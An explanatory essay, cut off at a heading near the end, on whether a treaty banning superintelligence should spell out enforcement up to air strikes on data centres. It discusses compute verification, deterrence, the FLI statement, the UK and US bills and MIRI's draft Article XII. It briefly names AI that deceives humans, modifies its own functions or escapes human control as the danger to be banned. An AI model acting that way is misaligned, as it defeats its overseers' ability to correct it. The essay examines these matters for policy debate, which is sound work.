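# Should an International Ban on Advanced AI Specify Its Enforcement, Including Military Force?

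## What a ban, its verification and its enforcement each do

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Some governments, researchers and campaigners want an international treaty that forbids anyone to build it, at least until scientists know how to do so safely. Many of them fear that people would lose control of it. Others worry about misuse, or about a war between states racing to build it first. Their proposals differ widely in how they would deal with violators. The Statement on Superintelligence, a 2025 public statement, calls only for a prohibition. Other proposals add inspections, controls on computer chips and economic sanctions. One published draft, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), authorises military strikes on data centres as a last resort.

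A treaty can prohibit an activity without specifying what happens to a state that goes ahead anyway. People may use "a ban" to mean only the prohibition, or the prohibition together with its verification and enforcement. Verification is how states check whether others obey the prohibition. Enforcement is what they do to stop or penalise a violation.

### One suspected training run

Suppose a treaty forbids any training run above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP). A training run is the computation that produces an AI model from data, and engineers measure its size by counting the arithmetic operations in it. Ruritania, a fictional country, is a party to the treaty. Satellite images show a large new building there with its own power station. An engineer who has left the country tells a foreign government that a run several times over the limit has begun inside the building.

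Even if the treaty contains only the prohibition, the other parties can accuse Ruritania of breaking a promise. Without the treaty, they could only object to the run as a policy they disliked. The prohibition also affects behaviour within countries, because a party normally has to forbid the activity to its own companies and citizens, most of whom obey the law. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, guesses that criminal penalties would cut the effort spent on frontier AI research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. Scher calls the figure speculative, and it depends on researchers believing that their own government would punish them. Criminal penalties would therefore do little if that government had ordered the run.

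Verification helps other states judge whether the engineer is right. Scher uses the word for anything that could make one party "justifiably more confident" that another is keeping the rules. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) distinguishes checking declared uses of computing power from searching for undeclared ones. If Ruritania has declared the building and claims to run a weather model there, inspectors can repeat parts of the declared computation and see whether the results match. They can also compare the total declared computation with the site's electricity use. If Ruritania has declared nothing, other states must rely on satellites, spies and informants, or on a right to demand entry at short notice.

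Inspectors may confirm the run, clear Ruritania of a false charge, or remain unsure. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that some doubt will always remain, because the access that would remove it would also expose military and commercial secrets, so governments have to decide how much doubt they can accept. Someone must then decide whether the evidence shows that Ruritania broke the treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention has separate procedures for establishing facts, deciding on non-compliance and imposing sanctions, according to *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2023), a study from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute.

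Even a firm finding of a violation does not stop the run. The American strategist Fred Iklé argued in a 1961 article, "After Detection—What?", that the consequences after detection decide whether a violator gains in the end. Roberts (2001), *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, sets out his argument at length. Iklé distinguished "restorative" military measures, which return the injured states to the position they would have held without the treaty, from punitive ones, which go further. Restoration deters weakly, because a state that expects nothing worse loses nothing by trying to cheat. Under a ban on superintelligence, the restorative response to Ruritania's run would also have the other parties restart their own, resuming the race they signed the treaty to prevent.

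### Why the rules attach to chips

Drafters usually write AI bans around chips and data centres because outsiders can see and count them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard account. Large training runs are detectable because they need thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. Suppliers can withhold chips, and inspectors can measure their capacity. Data, algorithms and finished models are far easier to share and copy. Few firms make the hardware. According to MIRI's *Summary* of its draft treaty, Nvidia designs most AI chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates them on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) adds that relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of the world's AI computing power. The MIRI draft accordingly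 requires monitoring of every "covered cluster", which is any group of chips with more capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100s. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in total in 2025.

Computing power is only a proxy for what a model can do, however, and the proxy gets worse with time. Barnett collects estimates that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the slowest rate, a result that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take about 10^23 in two years. At the fastest, it would take less than 3 × 10^20, far below the 10^22 at which the MIRI draft begins to monitor training runs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists other ways around a training limit. Developers can let a model compute for longer when it answers, use an existing model to build one of similar ability that needs less computation, or fine-tune an existing model,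 typically with less than 1 per cent of the original computation. Smuggling, and spreading training across many small sites, would also make measures of computing power less reliable.

Some proposals therefore restrict research too, which gives inspectors little to see. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations used in two prominent models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, came out of work on fewer than eight H100-equivalents, and knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) likewise concludes that only very tight caps on computing would dramatically slow such progress. Inspectors would have to monitor people instead. Scher puts the number of relevant researchers at thousands or tens of thousands and lists 28 possible mechanisms, including interviews, rewards for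 whistleblowers and auditors stationed inside companies. Some of the 28 are not ready for use. Barnett and Scher both work at MIRI, which wants a ban. Their openness about these gaps makes their accounts somewhat more credible, though the gaps also support MIRI's argument that governments should act soon.

### From lost benefits to air strikes

The mildest response to Ruritania would be to withdraw the benefits of treaty membership. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) points to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which a violator can lose access to peaceful nuclear technology. Under an AI treaty, Ruritania might lose technical help or the licences it needs to run its other data centres. This penalty works only on parties to the treaty. A state that has not accepted the treaty, called a non-party, is generally not bound by it and has no membership benefits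 to lose.

Trade and chip restrictions affect both. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes that signatories use export controls to limit non-signatories' access to high-end hardware. An embargo would stop Ruritania from expanding its data centre but would do little about the chips already inside, unless manufacturers had built in a lock. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* describes chips that deactivate when their owner exceeds a computing limit.

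Broader sanctions target the country or its rulers rather than the project, through frozen assets, visa bans or a halt to unrelated trade. More severe measures act directly on the data centre or its chips. Cyber sabotage could corrupt the computation or damage the cooling system, perhaps without revealing who did it. Seizure means taking the chips in transit or sending people into Ruritania to get them. An air strike would destroy the building and might kill those who work there.

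This order of severity is rough, since years of sanctions can hurt far more people than the sabotage of one site. How the measures work may matter more. Sanctions succeed only if Ruritania's government changes its mind, whereas successful sabotage, seizure or bombing stops the run whatever that government wants. Sanctions also have to work before the run finishes. After that, Ruritania has a model that fits on a few disks, and Barnett doubts that other states could ever verify the deletion of every copy.

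### Four ways to draft the clause

The treaty's drafters can leave enforcement out altogether. States then keep whatever rights to respond they have under general international law, and Ruritania has to guess how they will use them. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) offers one reason for leaving it out. It argues that if leaders understood how dangerous a race to superintelligence would be for everyone, the prospect of conflict might be "enforcement enough".

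A treaty can instead list penalties that don't include force. Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, *Measures to Redress a Situation and to Ensure Compliance, Including Sanctions*, lets the conference of member states act against a member that has ignored a request to correct a problem. *Information About the Convention*, from India's authority for the convention (NACWC), mentions restrictions on the offender's rights and privileges.

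The same article also provides for referring particularly grave cases to the UN Security Council, which can order sanctions or authorise force under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. A referral clause gives the Council no new powers. The clause sets who brings a case and when, but the Council's members decide whether and how to respond.

The remaining option is to write the authority to use force into the treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) does this in the MIRI draft, where "Protective Actions" covers sabotage, seizure and military action against both parties and non-parties. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that similar agreements often leave such matters implicit. A MIRI research agenda published six months earlier, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), listed as an open question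 whether states should codify red lines and deterrence in international agreements.

None of these choices determines what states will do. A government might bomb Ruritania's data centre even if the treaty never mentions force, or do nothing when the treaty permits it.

### Legitimacy, credibility and support

Disputes over enforcement often concern whether an action would be legitimate, which can mean several things. An action has legal legitimacy if it conforms to international law. A decision has procedural legitimacy if a fair and accountable body makes it under rules that apply to everyone. A rule or action has perceived legitimacy if states and publics believe it deserves obedience or acceptance. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) similarly distinguishes an institution that has the right to rule from one that is widely believed to have it.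 Its abstract also rejects the view that legitimacy is the same as legality based on state consent.

An enforcement measure can have one of these qualities and lack another. If a state bombed the Ruritanian data centre in breach of the UN Charter, nobody died, and most governments were privately relieved, the strike would be unlawful but widely accepted. Sanctions ordered by the Security Council in accordance with the Charter would be lawful, but many people would resent them if Ruritania's hospitals ran short of medicine. Roberts notes that critics attack sanctions for their social and economic effects as well as for their frequent failure. A treaty could also give every decision to a council of two powerful states. The council's rulings might be lawful among parties that had agreed to the arrangement, but still fall short on procedure if neither state would ever vote for measures against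 itself.

Credibility is the degree to which a potential violator expects others to carry out a threat. Ikle (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection alone will not deter a state, which must also fear that the consequences will outweigh its gains. In rough terms, let *p* be the chance that others detect the violation, *q* the chance that they then respond as threatened, *C* the cost of that response to the violator and *G* the gain from cheating. The threat deters if

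*p* × *q* × *C* > *G*.

Better verification raises *p*, and harsher enforcement terms raise *C*. A harsher threat may lower its credibility, *q*, if nobody believes that governments would carry it out. With a 90 per cent chance of detection and a 10 per cent chance of a response, the penalty has to be more than eleven times the gain to deter a violation. Superintelligence makes this condition harder to meet, because a government may expect a decisive and lasting advantage from being first, which would make *G* enormous. The formula assumes that Ruritania keeps its gain after punishment, but a response that stops the run in time also takes the gain away.

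Support is the willingness of governments to join a treaty and of the public to back it. It overlaps with perceived legitimacy but differs from it. A government might agree that nobody should build superintelligence and that a ban deserves to be obeyed, and still refuse to sign a treaty that would expose its own data centres to attack.

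## The case for agreeing the ban first and leaving enforcement open

Some campaigners want governments to agree on the ban first and negotiate inspections, penalties and the use of force later. Their best-known text is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American non-profit, published in October 2025. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Zvi Mowshowitz, an AI blogger who writes as thezvi, reproduced the statement and the dispute that followed. He also signed the statement.

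In a single sentence, the statement's signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. They do not ask anyone to stop building ordinary AI.

It does not mention a treaty or name anyone who would impose the prohibition. It sets no technical threshold at which a project becomes forbidden and gives no method for deciding whether scientists agree or the public consents. It also leaves out inspections, penalties, and any response to a state that ignores the prohibition.

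These gaps probably made it easier to sign. The first signatories listed include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Mike Mullen, once the most senior officer in the US armed forces. 32,214 people had signed when thezvi wrote. In a guest commentary for RUSI, a London defence think tank, a signatory counted more than 800 other prominent figures. FLI had been more specific in an earlier letter, from March 2023, which called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Opponents of AI regulation still use that letter to mock people who warn of extinction. Two months later, the Center for AI Safety published a single sentence calling the risk of extinction a global priority. It proposed no policy, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic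 and Google DeepMind all signed.

However, signing requires little commitment. A retired admiral's signature does not commit any country's navy to enforcing the ban, and a long list of signatories is almost no evidence of how many governments would admit inspectors.

### Two bills, strict at home and vague abroad

In September 2026 legislators in London and Washington put forward bills that would turn the demand into national law. The British one came from ControlAI, a campaign group, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel presented it to Parliament on 8 September. ControlAI's published draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, would make it a crime to develop superintelligence intentionally or recklessly. Individuals could face life in prison, and companies a fine of £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Courts would normally have to order the destruction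 of the models and hardware. Inspectors could enter business premises and test the systems there.

These offences apply only to activities in the United Kingdom. For the rest of the world, the draft requires the government to seek a treaty with "verification, inspection and enforcement arrangements" that give reasonable assurance of compliance. It does not specify the arrangements, though it adds that the parties should be able to take measures to induce other states to join. A separate section requires the government to plan how the armed forces, intelligence services and police would respond if a superintelligence project appeared at home or abroad. It does not authorise an attack. The plans might cover only the protection of power stations, and most members of Parliament would see only a summary.

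Senator Bernie Sanders and his co-sponsor, Representative Greg Casar, introduced the American bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on 23 September, according to their press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted. MeriTalk dated the introduction to 3 September, but that day a press release from Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, called the bill "forthcoming legislation", and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that the full text was not yet out.

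The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, seem to have narrowed their definition between their summary of 3 September and the later release. The summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which arguably describes models already on sale. The release covers only AI that exceeds human performance across most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity.

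The bill would ban such systems permanently. Stan (2026) explained in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that it would also pause work on any system whose training takes 10^25 operations or more. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had a full staff and clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Violators could spend up to 20 years in prison, and a court could dissolve companies, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

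The bill would make it US policy to pursue international agreements, coordinate with allies and use tools such as export controls. Of these, only export controls would put material pressure on an unwilling state. The sponsors' summaries do not mention force.

Neither bill is likely to pass. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the British government will not support Sobel's because it does not consider a ban the "right approach", although it is exploring narrower measures. Such private members' bills very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. The American bill had no number when its sponsors unveiled it, and it faces a Republican Congress. President Trump told the UN the day before the unveiling, "We will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil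 Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. His remark is weaker evidence about a treaty than it sounds, because he had just announced that his government would call all AI "super intelligence".

Britain and the United States already have police, courts and prisons, so the bills' drafters only had to choose the penalty for domestic offenders. No such institutions stand ready to act against a state, and the drafters left that problem to diplomats. Some people think an international agreement should come first. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Casar acknowledged that critics, some of them in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory pause at home without one. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the American campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but did not endorse their ban. He had earlier called for an "enforceable, verifiable"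 deal between Trump and Xi Jinping.

### Agreeing on the end before the means

People often agree that something should stop long before they agree on how to stop it. Max Tegmark, the president of FLI, argues that campaigners were right to demand a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". If they had first needed to settle the age limit, the inspectorate and the fines, factory owners could have kept them arguing for years. Governments would have even more to argue about with AI. The United States and China might each prefer that neither builds a machine nobody can control, yet still refuse to let the other's inspectors into their data centres. If the first agreement has to include inspection rules, a dispute over inspectors can block the ban too.

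The writer Scott Alexander defended the statement on related grounds, according to thezvi. He argued that a vague declaration can create common knowledge that people care, and that they can then work out specific plans. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. A minister may privately favour a ban but say nothing because she expects her colleagues and foreign counterparts to oppose it. If enough of them publicly declare their support, she learns that they share her view, and they know that she has learned it. Proposing a detailed plan is then less risky for her career.

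A prohibition may also stigmatize an activity before anyone can punish it. A company that openly pursues a forbidden technology may find it harder to recruit, borrow or buy insurance, and officials who support it have to justify doing so. Stigma may affect superintelligence more than most weapons because the work depends on a fairly small pool of researchers who could easily find other jobs. Some of them already want it to stop. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, quotes an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer who support the bill. The engineer called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of current development. An employee with such doubts could resign or inform the authorities more easily if the work were illegal. However, a handful of endorsements is weak evidence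 of what the whole workforce thinks. Stigma would probably have the least effect on a secret military project, whose staff may believe that they are protecting their country.

Supporters can also point out that governments have often built treaties in stages. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed its parties to protect the ozone layer without requiring them to cut any particular chemical. Two years later the Montreal Protocol limited production of the main ozone-depleting chemicals and restricted trade in them with non-parties. Less encouraging cases include the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, whose parties have never agreed on a system of verification, and the Soviet proposal of 1946 to outlaw atomic weapons first and settle inspections afterwards. The ozone negotiators also had the advantage that chemical companies could develop substitutes for the gases they gave up. AI negotiators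 would lack that advantage, because a government that believes a rival is close to superintelligence has no obvious alternative to getting there first.

### What happened with landmines and nuclear weapons

The 1997 Ottawa Convention, which forbids its parties to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel landmines, is the most encouraging precedent. Canada and a coalition of campaign groups took the negotiations outside the UN's usual disarmament forum, where any large military power could have blocked them. The treaty has no sanctions clause or provision for force. Parties report on their own stockpiles and must punish violations by people under their jurisdiction. They can also ask one another for explanations or send a fact-finding mission. More than 160 states have joined, and they have destroyed over 50 million stockpiled mines.

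The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan all stayed out of the mine-ban treaty, though the norm may still have influenced some of them. American forces have barely used anti-personnel mines since the Gulf War of 1991, but the United States suspended exports in 1992, five years before the treaty, so opinion was already changing. Russia mined large areas of Ukraine after its invasion in 2022. In 2024 the United States agreed to supply anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, which was a party to the treaty. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice that they would withdraw.

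These five countries broke no rule by leaving, so a penalty for violations would not have applied to them. Their departure suggests that the ban lasted while most parties saw little military use for landmines, and that some governments left when they came to believe they needed them. A state that fears losing a race to superintelligence would be under far greater pressure to leave.

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons took a similar approach to a weapon that its owners value much more. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt it, and it came into force in 2021. The drafters deliberately left some details for later. A nuclear-armed state that joins must destroy its weapons under the supervision of a "competent international authority", which the treaty does not name. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, so this arrangement has never been used. No NATO member has joined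 either. Supporters say that the treaty works by changing opinion, and they point to banks and pension funds that refuse to invest in companies making nuclear weapons. But the nuclear-armed states have continued to modernise their arsenals.

A ban on superintelligence would depend even more on who joined. If Canada destroys a landmine, that mine will never injure anyone, whatever Russia does, so every new party to the Ottawa Convention does some good. But a single superintelligence beyond human control could endanger every country, including those that had kept the ban. If 160 states without large AI companies signed and the United States and China did not, the danger would be about the same.

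A bare prohibition on AI might in one respect achieve more than the nuclear treaty has. Both the landmine treaty and the nuclear one forbid their parties to assist anyone in the banned activity. The main nuclear powers can build warheads without help from the treaty's members, but leading AI developers rely on chips that Taiwanese factories make with Dutch machines. If the Netherlands joined an AI treaty with the same rule on assistance, and interpreted it strictly, it would have to stop its companies from knowingly supplying a superintelligence project, even though the treaty contained no sanctions. The Dutch government might well be unwilling to cut off an American project.

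### Who would show that it was safe?

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy who once advised the White House, objects to the statement for a different reason. According to thezvi, he called it counterproductive and silly, and said that any version governments could put into practice "would not feel nice to sign".

Ball's argument starts from the first condition for lifting the ban, that scientists agree superintelligence can be safe. Theory and experiments on weaker systems may never convince them, in which case somebody would have to build superintelligence, or something close to it, and study it while everybody else stayed away from the technology. Governments would therefore need a sanctioned body with the sole right to build superintelligence and enough power to stop its competitors. thezvi sums up the feared result as a "global organization with essentially unchecked power", which Ball regards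 as worse than having no ban. If he is right, people who signed the statement as a simple appeal for caution were also endorsing an institution that many of them would reject.

Ball qualified his objection in an exchange with Alexander, who had compared the statement to early calls for the abolition of slavery. Ball replied that he would have "remained silent" if the statement had opposed superintelligence forever. He was troubled by the promise to lift the ban after proof of safety, because he could not see how existing research would continue. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the statement, was surprised. He had assumed the condition was a concession to people like Ball.

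Both bills would impose a permanent ban, and neither appoints anyone to build superintelligence. The British draft also binds the Crown, so the government could not run its own project, and it rules out the defence that the work was meant to bring benefits. Ball's worry about a licensed monopoly therefore has much less force against the bills than against the statement. His more general worry about concentrated power still applies, because the American bill would let one department decide which companies may build advanced AI. The British one would let a minister halt a company's work for renewable periods of up to six months, even if the company had broken no rule.

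Defenders of the statement deny that a ban must lead to the institution Ball describes. One, whom thezvi identifies only as Simeon, argued that governments already ban unsafe technologies without centralising power, and that developers can prove safety before they build. thezvi agrees that Ball offers too few choices, but doubts that anyone could ever prove a superintelligence safe. He thinks developers could only reduce the risk to an acceptable level, as they do with other technologies. He adds that Ball's alternative, building superintelligence soon after it becomes possible, is not an appealing policy to sign either.

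These replies defend the statement well, since it only rejects haste. They are less convincing about how the ban would end. Drug regulators don't manufacture medicines, but they rely on trials in which a limited number of people take the drug. A trial of superintelligence might endanger everyone at once, so somebody would eventually have to decide who could run the first one and under whose control.

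### Forbidding a result that nobody has yet produced

Lawyers who have advised technology companies also object that the statement forbids a result, a system that outperforms everyone at nearly everything. A prosecutor could not show that a system met this description until someone had built it, and by then the courts might be powerless. Before then, a company's lawyers could plausibly argue that its next model was only slightly better than its last. Every step towards superintelligence might be lawful except the final one, which nobody could identify in advance. The problem would be worse in a treaty, because a suspected state would interpret the definition for itself.

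The usual remedy is to restrict things that people can observe earlier. The British draft still defines superintelligence by its potential effect, as AI that could seriously damage national security by overcoming or evading the armed forces, government, intelligence services and police. But it also makes companies account for their computing power, and it lists four "precursor skills" of hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technologies. If a developer's work materially improves any of these skills, the court presumes a substantial risk of superintelligence. The draft also makes automated AI research an offence in itself, on the view that AI able to improve other AI would bring superintelligence closer. The American bill sets its pause at 10^25 operations and bans systems with "precursor characteristics", including the ability to deceive humans or modify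 their own functions.

These rules give an inspector something to look for, but they also revive the disagreements that the statement avoided. Better programming ability tends to make a model better at hacking, and the British draft would require developers to manage abilities that carry over in this way. A company that sells programming assistants could therefore have its main product come under suspicion. Many people who would sign a sentence against superintelligence would oppose such rules.

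Kokotajlo accepts that the statement is "not an actual detailed policy proposal" and that much work remains. Ball responds to the comparison with child-labour laws by arguing that those laws are far easier to apply. thezvi grants this but doubts that it matters to the principle. It matters a good deal to a treaty, however. An inspector can see a child at a loom, and everyone broadly knew what the campaigners meant long before legislators fixed an age, but nobody has a comparably clear idea of what the last training run before superintelligence would look like.

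The case for postponing agreement on penalties is much stronger than the case for postponing definitions. Governments could sign a treaty this year and spend the next five years negotiating penalties. But if they also postponed defining what the treaty bans, a country could sign in good faith, start a training run the next morning and deny that the treaty covered it.

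## The case for writing force into the treaty

Other supporters of a ban want the treaty to state what governments will do to a country that defies it, up to an air strike. The best known is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and has warned about superintelligence for more than twenty years. In March 2023, days after FLI asked for a six-month pause, TIME published his response, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. He wanted governments to close every large cluster of AI chips, including their own military ones, cap the computing power anyone could use to train an AI system, and track every chip sold. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster anyway, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He wrote that governments should fear a war less than a breach of the moratorium, and should announce that they would accept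 some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs.

A reporter soon raised the article at a White House press briefing. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* accused him of asking readers to fear a hypothetical danger more than the nuclear war his policy might cause. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that he wanted governments to commit in advance to pre-emptive strikes, even on nuclear powers. Others said that he had called for violence.

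Yudkowsky answered on Twitter that every law rests on force, and that people who call for a law are not usually accused of inciting violence. The nuclear risk he had in mind was retaliation by a nuclear-armed country after a conventional strike on its data centre. He had not proposed using nuclear weapons. Sanctions can starve families and wars kill people, and he thought that threatening such things was morally not very different from doing them, even if nobody had to carry out the threat. He had been frank about these harms partly so that honest opponents could argue that the ban was not worth them.

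He is right that nothing in the passage invites a private person to attack anyone. But he did ask states to attack a country that had not attacked them or signed their agreement, and he conceded that this would be extraordinary.

### Lawful force and private violence

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, an April 2026 essay he wrote after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. He says openly that a ban on superintelligence invokes force, and tries to explain why this differs from throwing a firebomb.

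His example is taxation. Someone who refuses to pay, then refuses to pay the fine, and then tries to escape from jail may eventually be shot. Hardly anyone lives in fear of this, because people know the rule and can pay. In a well-run country, force comes from a short list of authorities whose rules an ordinary person can learn, so people can predict and avoid it, whereas the victim of a firebombing has no rule to follow. The authorities' rules may still be unjust.

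Yudkowsky also argues that private violence would fail. If an attacker ruined one AI company, its competitors would buy the chips it no longer needed. If one researcher died, another would probably make the same discovery a few months later. A ban has to hold in every country, and only states can impose that. He supports lawful strikes only to protect a ban that already works almost everywhere, because destroying one data centre would likewise achieve very little while all the others kept running.

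One commenter on the essay agreed that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism but argued that states don't reliably provide it, because governments often make exceptions to their own rules. The comparison with taxation is even weaker between countries, because a taxpayer deals with a few tax offices and can go to court, while a government that wants to avoid an air strike may have to guess what dozens of foreign governments would treat as evidence against it. Whether it could guess correctly depends a good deal on how the drafters write the clause.

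### What Article XII allows

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. The book's website carries *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Its drafters say they are not well versed in international law and offer the text as an illustration, so small errors in the wording matter less than which powers it gives to whom.

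Under Article XII, a party may take Protective Actions when there is "credible evidence" that a state or anyone else is carrying out activities aimed at developing or deploying superintelligence in violation of the treaty, or "imminently intends" to. The article sets no standard of proof and does not specify who must be convinced. Its one presumption is that anyone who exceeds the treaty's training limits without permission from the treaty's agency is aiming for superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

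That is a grave intention to presume from a training run of 10^24 operations. Scher and colleagues, who set the same limit in MIRI's November 2025 draft, chose it because they expect models of that size to be safe with current algorithms. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that they place near the state of the art in August 2025, took three times as much computation to train. The parties would therefore be presuming an aim that the run almost certainly could not achieve. Scher and colleagues defend a low limit by arguing that nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so governments have to stop well short of the danger.

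Any Protective Action must be necessary and proportionate, and parties should use it only as a last resort. They must normally begin with milder measures, such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. These are only examples, so a government need not try them all, and the draft sets no minimum period for any of them. Parties may also skip milder measures in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations", which the draft does not define.

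The permitted measures include cyber sabotage, the seizure of covered clusters, and military action to disable or destroy AI hardware. A party may also disable particular facilities that directly enable AI development. The article does not mention killing or capturing researchers, though its list is not exhaustive. It also does not specify whether a chip factory or a data centre's power station directly enables development, and a government might argue that it does.

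Other paragraphs limit what an attacker may do. It may not use a Protective Action as a pretext for taking territory or resources, changing a regime or pursuing a wider war. The draft forbids permanent occupation but not temporary occupation. The attacker must minimise harm to civilians and essential services "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", a qualification that a military commander could interpret very broadly.

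The attacker must also publish a Protective Action Statement, which explains the purpose, identifies the activities and assets under attack, and commits the attacker to stop once stated conditions are met. It can delay publication until security permits, so the target might not see the conditions until after the attack. The action must end as soon as the agency certifies that the dangerous activity has stopped, the target verifiably surrenders or destroys its chips, or the attacker itself decides that the threat has passed. Another paragraph makes an "AIAI" responsible for confirming that the threat is over. The draft never defines this term, which is apparently an older name for the agency.

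The most unusual promise is not to retaliate. The parties agree not to treat another party's "measured" Protective Action as a provocation, and not to answer it with reprisals or sanctions. If the action meets the article's requirements, they also agree not to call it aggression or a justification for using force. A government that joins therefore accepts in advance that others may bomb a data centre on its territory and that it will not respond with force. Its obvious way out would be to claim that the strike was disproportionate and that the promise did not apply.

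Afterwards the treaty's executive council reviews the action. If it finds that the attacker acted unnecessarily, disproportionately or against the wrong target, it can use the remedies available for other violations, including extra monitoring, surrender of AI hardware and a call for sanctions. The council could also recommend a Protective Action, though that seems of little use against a state whose offence was an excessive air strike.

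### A defensive coalition that reaches outsiders

The powers in Article XII apply to parties and non-parties, including states that have withdrawn from the treaty. A party can withdraw by giving 12 months' notice that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. During those months it must transfer its covered clusters and chip-making equipment to approved recipients abroad, or make them permanently unusable. After withdrawing, it can still face Protective Actions if credible evidence points to work on superintelligence.

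Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these duties go further than the withdrawal clauses they could readily find in older treaties. They cite the sanctions that the Security Council imposed on North Korea in 2006, after it had left the NPT and tested a nuclear weapon. The sanctions show that a state can face penalties after leaving a treaty, but they are weaker support for letting individual governments use force, because the Council acted under its own powers and North Korea kept its weapons.

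They want the ban to reach outsiders because one limited to its members would probably cause only a short delay. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped, a developer elsewhere would probably catch up within a couple of years. Yudkowsky makes the same point in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, arguing that if data centres were legal only in Iceland, companies could build superintelligence there and endanger everyone.

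The November draft presents its members as a defensive coalition led by the United States and China. Its parties declare that developing superintelligence anywhere would threaten all of them, and invoke the right of self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, a claim that many international lawyers would dispute. Scher and colleagues expect the two countries to have enough influence to bring in nearly all the others. Members would receive security and supervised use of AI chips. Outsiders would face export controls, sanctions if necessary, and force as a last resort.

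The AI coalition differs from an ordinary defensive alliance because it could respond to a training run that has harmed nobody, whereas NATO members promise to respond to an armed attack on one of them. Its members also promise less to one another. NATO's treaty obliges each member to assist an ally under attack, though each chooses how. Under Article XII a party "may" act, and Article I requires the others only to assist reasonable measures or at least not to impede them. If every member waited for another to use force, none would be breaking the treaty.

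### Two councils, neither of which has to approve a strike

The versions of Article XII on the book's website and in the November report are nearly identical. Their drafters disagree about who should run the treaty.

| | If Anyone Builds It | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Council members | The five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states | The United States and China at first, with room for others |
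| Usual voting rule | Majority | Consensus |
| Can one member block an inspection at short notice? | No | Yes |
| Can one member block a recommendation to use force? | No | Yes |
| Must the council approve a strike beforehand? | No | No |

In a fifteen-member body, eight votes are enough to order a short-notice inspection, which both drafts call a challenge inspection, and no permanent member of the Security Council can veto it. In a two-member body, Washington or Beijing can block an inspection by refusing to agree.

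The council may recommend Protective Actions, but neither draft requires a government to wait for that recommendation before launching a strike. Scher and colleagues hope governments will wait, and they have drafted a fast procedure for disputes between parties, in which an accused government must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and answer it within five days. But they concede that no agreement can stop a party from taking whatever action it considers necessary for its security.

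China's seat on the two-member council would therefore give it no veto over an American strike. The consensus rule also seems to cover condemnations, so the United States could probably block one afterwards. On the larger council, eight governments could condemn an American strike even if the United States objected.

### A hidden cluster in a country outside the treaty

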